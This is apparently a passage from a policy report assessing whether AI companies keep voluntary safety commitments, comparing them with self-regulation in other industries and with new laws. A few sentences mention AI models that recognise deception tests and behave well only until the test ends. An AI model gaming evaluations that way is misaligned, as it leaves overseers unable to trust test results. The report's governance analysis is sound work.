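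Established companies may also want regulation for a more selfish reason, since they would gain from rules that newcomers could not afford to follow. Critics have accused them of seeking such protection. The race models cannot be used to tell which motive is at work, because in most of them fewer competitors also means less danger. The staff letter is somewhat better evidence of sincere concern than the executives' statements, because an individual researcher gains less from keeping out a new competitor. But employees of a successful company may own shares in it, so they may have a financial interest too.

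Actions that set a company back are better evidence of its commitment to safety than statements are. OpenAI paused a training run in August, and Anthropic has delayed one for security work. But developers have also weakened some earlier pledges to pause, and investors expect growth. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. Companies have to earn a return on that spending, which makes a lead more valuable and a slowdown more expensive.

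The most likely explanation is that the trap is real and that companies also have a commercial interest in how they escape it. The trap isn't permanent in the models, and it would weaken if leads became less valuable, if companies could see each other's work, or if their leaders expected to bear a large enough share of the harm themselves. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual description of the race and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. Whether the usual description fits does depend on such estimates, and company leaders disagree about them.

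The trap also excuses companies less than they sometimes suggest, because a company can still choose caution even when acting alone puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve their models. In the two-lab example, a lab that does this while its rival races loses 8, but it cuts the chance of disaster from 25 to 15 percent.

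## Have the companies kept their voluntary promises?

AI companies have kept many of the promises that required little sacrifice, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and publishing safety frameworks. They have done worse on promises to give up large amounts of compute or stop training. OpenAI reportedly gave its best-known safety team far less compute than it had pledged, and four leading developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Outsiders cannot check much of this record because the companies rarely committed to publishing evidence of what they did.

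### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI made the most specific promise about safety research in *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. The company said that over four years it would devote a fifth of "the compute we've secured to date" to working out how humans could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It admitted that nobody at the company knew how to do this. A new Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, would try to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to align more powerful systems.

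The pledge covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by then. On the most generous reading, it had to give this research 20 chips until July 2027. If its capacity has grown as fast as the world's, about 3.3-fold a year, it had almost 3,600 chips by July 2026, and the 20 would be less than 0.6 percent of them, down from 20 percent in July 2023.

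For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but these people said managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

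Most sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. One source disagreed and said the problems had existed from the start.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. According to Goldman (2024), Bloomberg reported that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's wider research. Holmes saw some merit in the reorganisation in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded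 to Leike by promising rigorous testing and a closer link between safety work and the models under development.

That summer, five American senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The company replied that it would continue to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It said it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not one team. Altman then said in a post, reproduced by NDTV, that the promise was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

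OpenAI is right that the original announcement did not reserve the compute for one team. In it, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said that many teams would contribute. But the promised compute was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described work on the safety of current products, such as ChatGPT, as additional to that. Altman's version is much easier to satisfy than the original, because a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving out dangerous recipes counts as a "safety effort".

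The wording also left the timing open. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. According to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team had received about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. That would have been on schedule under the third reading. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise to the letter, or may already have done so, but it did not keep it in the sense that the researchers it hired reasonably expected.

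Nothing that came later was a clear replacement. In September 2024 OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AI benefit everyone. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and reassigned its seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI has continued technical work, and its *Alignment Research Blog* describes new methods such as a more efficient way to find useful data for safety tests. In August 2026 Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi, but he gave no figure. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how much it has since used for aligning superintelligence.

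### Promises to the White House

OpenAI's pledge was unusual because it included a specific number. In the same month, OpenAI and six other companies made eight vaguer commitments to the White House, and nine more companies later joined them. They promised to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, reward outsiders who report faults, label AI-generated content, report on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI for problems such as climate change.

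*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the companies' original wording. The researchers searched, partly with an AI search tool, for documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point wherever a document showed that a company had done what it promised.

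The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence, while OpenAI had 17. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, had the six highest scores. These companies may take safety more seriously, but they are also large developers with more staff to write reports.

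Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof of protection, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. A company that guards its weights well may not want to reveal its methods to thieves, and some of the 11 build few models of their own. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly.

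The scores are also a poor measure of how much ethics and safety research a company does. Under the commitment to study risks to society, one question was whether the company advances AI safety research, and a company with one good paper could get the same point as one with a hundred. The scores cannot show whether a promise changed anything either, since some companies already tested their models before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did because of it.

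The commitments did not cover every new model. For the first seven companies, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The later version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company could therefore release a weaker new model without testing it and argue that it had broken no promise.

### Frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies made a more demanding promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that defined intolerable risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The promise to publish was easy to check. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai).

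The other 12 companies published frameworks that varied widely in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

This is a severe standard for a young industry, and it comes from earlier work by some of the same people at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. But the comparison between companies is harder to dismiss. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20 percent, and matching the best competitors would have earned 75 percent. Seven of the 12 companies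 scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the difficulty of the technology is a poor excuse for that, because appointing an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough.

Loose wording makes many of the promises hard to break. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and often do not specify who makes the final decision. A company that promises to consider a pause if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon could keep that promise by holding one meeting and deciding to continue. Stelling and colleagues scored only companies' written frameworks, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

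### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as written policies. The summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, harms from current products and readiness for much more powerful AI. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, and each chose how to weight the indicators.

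| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Readiness for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

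The three companies that failed to keep their promises are from the United States, China and France. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no safety framework two years after the Seoul summit.

The institute is not a neutral judge. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Two of the 37 indicators track whether a company completed the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can reasonably reject that call and still run good safety tests. These two indicators alone cannot explain the low grades, but a panel with different views might have graded more generously, especially on extreme risks. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential,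 so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. Its customers decide how to adapt and use its models, and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The first point is a fair objection to grades that depend on a developer's control over its users. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework. A developer can still test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing the weights, which it can't recall afterwards.

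### Weaker pledges to pause

The index's most important finding about promises is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. Anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new policies, so it depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do.

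OpenAI changed its safety framework in April 2025. It had said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new policy, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the dangers it tests for under the framework, and said it would address persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring users.

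Parts of the same revision were improvements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, praises the new framework's clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together, and its attention to models that misbehave while in use inside the company. But it also criticises OpenAI for not specifying how reliable its safeguards have to be, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

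### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's change attracted more criticism because its original pledge was among the strictest. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and required certain safeguards at each level. If Anthropic's models became more dangerous faster than it could put the safeguards in place, it had to stop training more powerful ones until it caught up, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

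Version 3, published in February 2026, removed that unconditional duty. Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, and whether it would pause depends partly on its competitors. In exchange, the new policy puts more emphasis on disclosure. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and has committed to having third parties review these reports and check whether it follows its own procedures.

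Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would then set the pace, and the company that stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic also argued that some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting models from theft by a determined government, were impossible for any company to provide alone.

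The index's reviewers were unconvinced. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company reverse it. The reviewers mainly worry that every developer can now excuse itself by pointing to the others, which encourages them all to lower their standards. The institute quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, as saying that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the policies, which allow companies to consider such a release but do not commit them to it.

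Anthropic's argument is strongest if its rivals would carry on regardless and its own research makes their models safer too. But it already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and with competition it nearly always would. A pledge that a company drops for that reason could never have restrained it much. There is no public evidence that Anthropic was about to breach the old policy, so the change may not have altered any decision yet.

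A conditional promise can still be useful if the condition is precise. A company could promise to stop training within 30 days if three named rivals agreed to do the same and an auditor confirmed that they had. In the race models, companies that can see and match each other's restraint sometimes sustain it. The existing offers are much less precise. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have supported the option of a joint pause, but none has offered to move first, and their proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

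### Promises kept, and good reasons to change them

The companies have kept some significant promises. In Wang and colleagues' study, at least one company earned full marks on six of the eight White House commitments. OpenAI also did much of what a safety framework is meant to ensure when it was testing the model that became GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. It concluded that it could not rule out that the model had a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, and announced this just a day later in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

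OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work with the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that much of this work was still on hold until it could move to more secure systems, and that safety and alignment research would move first. According to Constantin, Anthropic saw no need to pause, so OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its closest rival. OpenAI was more careful than its policy on matching rivals might have suggested, although the break-in at Hugging Face was probably part of the reason.

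Access for outsiders has also improved. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The value of these assessments will depend on whether the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

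Safety frameworks have also become more detailed. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and risks from using models inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control, incident reports, outside experts, who is responsible for each risk, and the procedure for changing the framework. However, OpenAI (2026) says it published the document to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, so not all of this progress is voluntary.

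Some promises should change. A company that promised in 2023 to run a particular test for deception should not rely on that test now if its models can recognise it and behave well until it ends. Early frameworks were guesses about systems that did not yet exist, and a company that could never correct its framework would probably make very cautious promises or none. Wang and colleagues also note that voluntary commitments let companies try different methods.

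It can be hard to tell whether a company has corrected a commitment or weakened it. A company can replace a useless test with a better one and keep the protection it promised, but changing "we will pause" to "we may consider a pause" removes some of that protection, even if the company has a good argument for the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and often without a list of changes that would let outsiders judge them.

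By this measure, Anthropic handled its policy change better than OpenAI handled the 20 percent pledge. Anthropic published the new version and defended it, so critics could compare the texts and respond to its reasons. OpenAI never announced a change to its promise. It described the promise more broadly each time someone asked, and it has not published the figures that would show whether it kept either version.

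## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

AI companies have made voluntary promises for only a few years, while some other industries have policed themselves for decades, with widely varying results. American nuclear operators built an inspection system, backed by a regulator, that many experts consider a success. The chemical industry's programme had little measurable effect on pollution. Tobacco companies paid for research that misled the public. In 2025, Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary payments with a compulsory levy.

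### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's own polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one careless firm could damage them all. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, made its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme with six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

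The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for the results. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

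King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that American factories must file. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. Only 130 firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants. For each plant, King and Lenox added up the releases of 246 chemicals:

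toxic emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the smallest accidental spill that requires emergency action. It is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a typical plant of each size in each branch of the industry would emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

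Members of the programme polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same branch. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half during the decade, and emissions fell faster after the programme began. But the faster decline came from non-members, while members improved no faster than before.

King and Lenox blame opportunism. A company with a poor record has a lot to gain from joining, because membership makes it look like the careful firms. After it joins, public pressure eases and it has less reason to improve. The companies were also protecting a shared reputation, and a trade association can do that by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

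The study is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. Members improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method, so the size of any benefit is very uncertain.

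In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King describes how the industry responded to the criticism by changing the programme's leaders, bringing in outside inspectors and designing a way to discipline firms that broke the rules. He was hopeful because members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. He also found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears, although this could be due to good publicity as much as to safer plants.

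Later studies of outside certification, which became compulsory for members in 2005, are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) finds no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) finds no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small effect, especially on accidents, which are rare. One possible reason for the weak results is that the law had caught up with the programme, so certifying that companies met its requirements would seldom change much. According to Quality Digest, 87 percent of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 percent did in 2002.

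AI companies' safety frameworks resemble the original codes, because each company sets its own limits and largely judges for itself whether it has kept to them. The chemical industry's experience suggests that an outside audit could confirm that a developer followed its procedures without making its models any safer. King and Lenox could measure results in that industry because the law made factories report their emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable public record covers the harm each developer's models cause, so it would be harder to find out whether audits had made the models safer.

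### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 threatened every American company with a nuclear plant. By the end of the year, these companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the first detailed study of the resulting change in safety standards. The title means that one careless operator could ruin all the companies.

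The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) drew on Rees when it considered INPO as a model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing its report. The plant then had to respond with a plan to fix any problems.

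INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president privately revealed all the grades to the industry's 26 chief executives. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant shut down. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

Poor grades also cost companies money, because their shared insurer charged badly rated sites higher premiums. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had ever left. In a newsletter about insurance for AI, Reddy points out that American law makes every nuclear operator pay extra premiums after a major accident at any operator's plant. This gives operators a reason to watch each other, as Friedman's proposal for shared liability would do for AI developers.

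The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs this system with its power to order a plant to close. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At the Peach Bottom plant in the 1980s, INPO's inspectors found safety problems throughout, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response, and its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. When the owner submitted a plan to reopen it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

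INPO's findings therefore changed expensive decisions, which ethics staff at technology companies often fail to do. During its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular faults, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed because the NRC and the insurers inspect the same plants.

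The system has also missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the top of the reactor. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reported that INPO blamed a habit of putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might share it. The public learned of INPO's findings only because someone leaked its confidential report to the New York Times. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with inspectors, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the inspections work.

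INPO now has trouble recruiting new companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, although several others said they might. Many of the newcomers have Silicon Valley founders and have never built a reactor. They were also in a hurry, because the programme aimed to start nuclear reactions by 4 July. The NRC, meanwhile, planned to inspect plants less often, partly because it trusted the industry's own safety culture. AI developers are more like these start-ups than like the electricity companies that founded INPO.

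### Tobacco companies' research

A company can spend generously on research into the harm its product causes and still mislead people. In 1954 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up a research committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Hill had convinced the executives that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies used their research funding to amplify the views of scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

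Accurate research can still mislead. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes how another industry body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, paid for studies of asthma in poor city neighbourhoods. Philip Morris had already argued that other people's smoke was not to blame for children's breathing problems, citing research that linked the problems to damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cookers. All of these can affect a child's breathing, but a large collection of accurate studies that left out smoke would still give parents the wrong idea.

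The tobacco industry did not stop on its own. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that the 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Tobacco Institute, and that a 2006 court ruling barred American companies from re-creating them. In the ruling, Judge Kessler wrote that the companies had sold their product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success" (CNN Money, 2006).

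Research on newer products shows a similar pattern. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Of the studies whose authors had no financial conflict of interest, 95.1 percent found potential harm, compared with 7.7 percent of those that tobacco companies funded. Differences in the questions the two groups studied may explain some of the gap, but companies can also influence the evidence by choosing which questions to study.

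Tobacco companies would have looked responsible by the measures most people use for AI, such as the number of papers or the money spent, and they could easily have met a minimum for research spending. They failed because they avoided the question that mattered in their research and did not change what they sold in response to the results.

The comparison with AI has clear limits, because cigarette companies hid the dangers of their products for decades, while the heads of leading AI companies have publicly warned that theirs could cause a catastrophe. But a developer's incentives are closer to a tobacco company's when the harm comes from ordinary, profitable use. If heavy use of chatbots weakened students' concentration, for example, a developer could fund excellent research on exam stress, poor sleep and social media, and none on chatbots. Company funding for AI academics could skew their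 choice of topics in the same way.

### Gambling companies in Britain

Until April 2025, gambling companies in Britain paid voluntarily for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, so a company could leave the cost to its rivals. Some of the money went to charities that run prevention and treatment services. In its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* of the new levy, the government called the voluntary contributions "crucial", but it wanted all licensed companies to pay their fair share. It also wanted larger, protected funding that people could trust, with government oversight.

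The levy is 0.1 to 1.1 percent of a company's gross gambling yield, the money it keeps after paying winnings but before operating costs, according to Lewis Silkin's *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced* (2024). The rate depends partly on how much harm is associated with each kind of gambling.

The charity GamCare, in *The Statutory Levy*, described the £90 million to £100 million a year that the levy was expected to raise as a "significant expansion" on the voluntary system. The levy raised more than that in its first year, just under £120 million. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026) that 20 percent goes to research, 30 percent to prevention and 50 percent to treatment. Research therefore gets almost £24 million, and even a company on the top rate pays only 0.22 percent of its yield for research. By comparison, UKRI's *UK’s largest independent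 gambling harms research centre launches* conservatively estimates that harmful gambling costs the British economy £1.4 billion a year.

Companies also lost their influence over how the money is spent. The research share goes to UKRI, Britain's public research funder. The government said the industry would have no say, according to Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*. UKRI has since used levy money to set up a research centre, and says a lack of good independent evidence has been a major barrier to effective policy.

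Some arguments about independence have continued since the change. UKRI's first call for proposals allowed some partnerships with industry, and one critic, Prochaska, said that even the clarified rules could still allow partners with gambling money (Times Higher Education, *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*). The switch was also hard on charities, and the government had to set up a temporary fund while it worked out a permanent arrangement (Civil Society, *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m*, 2026). It is too early to know whether the research will reduce harm.

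The levy shows that a government can make companies pay for research without letting them choose the researchers. It relies on a licensing system that already identifies who has to pay, but British and American AI developers need no comparable licence. A levy on AI developers would also not give researchers access to unreleased models.

### When self-policing works, and how AI compares

In his later account, King says successful programmes need a direct penalty for companies that break the rules, impartial checks, and a forum where members can discuss and change the rules. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, say INPO did better than Responsible Care because it had far fewer members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish a company that cheated.

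| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | AI developers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it is serious |
| Few companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limited competition | Yes | No | No |
| Skilled inspectors with inside access | Yes | No | At some companies |
| Penalties for poor performance | Yes | Rarely, if ever | Few |
| A regulator behind the industry body | Yes | No | No |

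AI developers have the beginnings of an industry body. According to Lawfare, every major frontier laboratory except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates risk management among its members. But the forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. A developer that dislikes one of its rules can leave without losing its insurance or its permission to operate.

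Access for inspectors has improved most. The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could do much of what INPO's teams do. But a bad report would not automatically raise a developer's insurance premiums, and its chief executive would not have to explain the result to rivals at an annual meeting.

Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange in AI. Nuclear plants use a small number of well-known designs, so an engineer can inspect another company's plant without learning many commercial secrets. An OpenAI researcher who inspected Anthropic's next model might learn what OpenAI needs to overtake Anthropic. The oil spill commission expected the same difficulty with drilling technology, and noted that oil companies feared being accused of breaking competition law if they worked together on safety. AI developers could reduce the risk of exposing secrets by using inspectors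 who don't work for a rival.

Fear of a shared disaster may not be enough either. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators had good reason to think another accident would ruin them all. But when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its maker's rivals may gain customers. An industry body founded on shared fear would therefore have more reason to deal with catastrophes than with bias or addiction.

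INPO is also a better model for applying existing research than for producing new research. Its inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like, and they spread good practice between plants. Nobody knows how to align and monitor the most powerful AI models reliably, so an AI inspectorate would need a lot of new research before it knew what to demand. Voluntary funding for such research can fade. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, the oil industry promised significant money for cleanup research, but the oil spill commission found that companies soon forgot this promise "as memories dimmed".

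These comparisons cannot show how often self-policing works, because the cases are famous partly for their striking results. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about AI, but they base their lessons on aviation and nuclear power, where voluntary bodies helped improve safety. One could just as easily pick failures. The oil spill commission describes an American programme, begun in 2004, that let investment banks assess their own risks and collapsed in the financial crisis, and a voluntary plan for coal ash that preceded a spill of more than a billion gallons in Tennessee. Comparing industries with and without safety codes would not solve the problem, because, as Nash explains, trade associations tend to adopt codes where the public already distrusts the industry or thinks it unsafe.

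Comparing the same companies under different rules avoids some of these problems. From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the difference to safety culture and regulation, though local conditions may explain part of it. It noted that the American industry's trade association had spent years opposing the kind of safety system that many companies in the Gulf of Mexico already used in the North Sea.

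## What does outside pressure add, and where does it fall short?

As of December 2026, no law in force requires frontier developers to do a set amount of ethics and safety research. European and American rules do require them to assess dangers, document their methods and report serious accidents. Companies wrote fuller safety frameworks as these rules approached, but at least one weakened a major promise after they took effect. Evaluators, lawsuits and campaign money also put pressure on developers. Some newer proposals would reserve a minimum share of compute or spending for safety, but no government has tried one.

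### What the binding rules require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Their developers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

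California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about risks from models they use internally, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this.

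New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | Minimum amount of research |
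|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |

A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, but a $1 million fine in California would be 0.002 percent of its revenue.

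The European act comes closest to requiring research. A developer that has to find out whether its model can help with a cyberattack must run a study, and may need new methods to reduce a risk it discovers. But the developer proposes its own standard for acceptable risk and can stop once it meets that standard. SB 53 requires less, because a company can comply by describing the tests it already runs. But the law calls for a public computing cluster, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. The cluster could give universities some of the compute they lack if the state pays for it.

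SB 53 also covers few of the questions that responsible AI researchers study. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That definition would exclude, for example, a chatbot that makes thousands of teenagers lonelier.

### Whether the rules have changed behaviour

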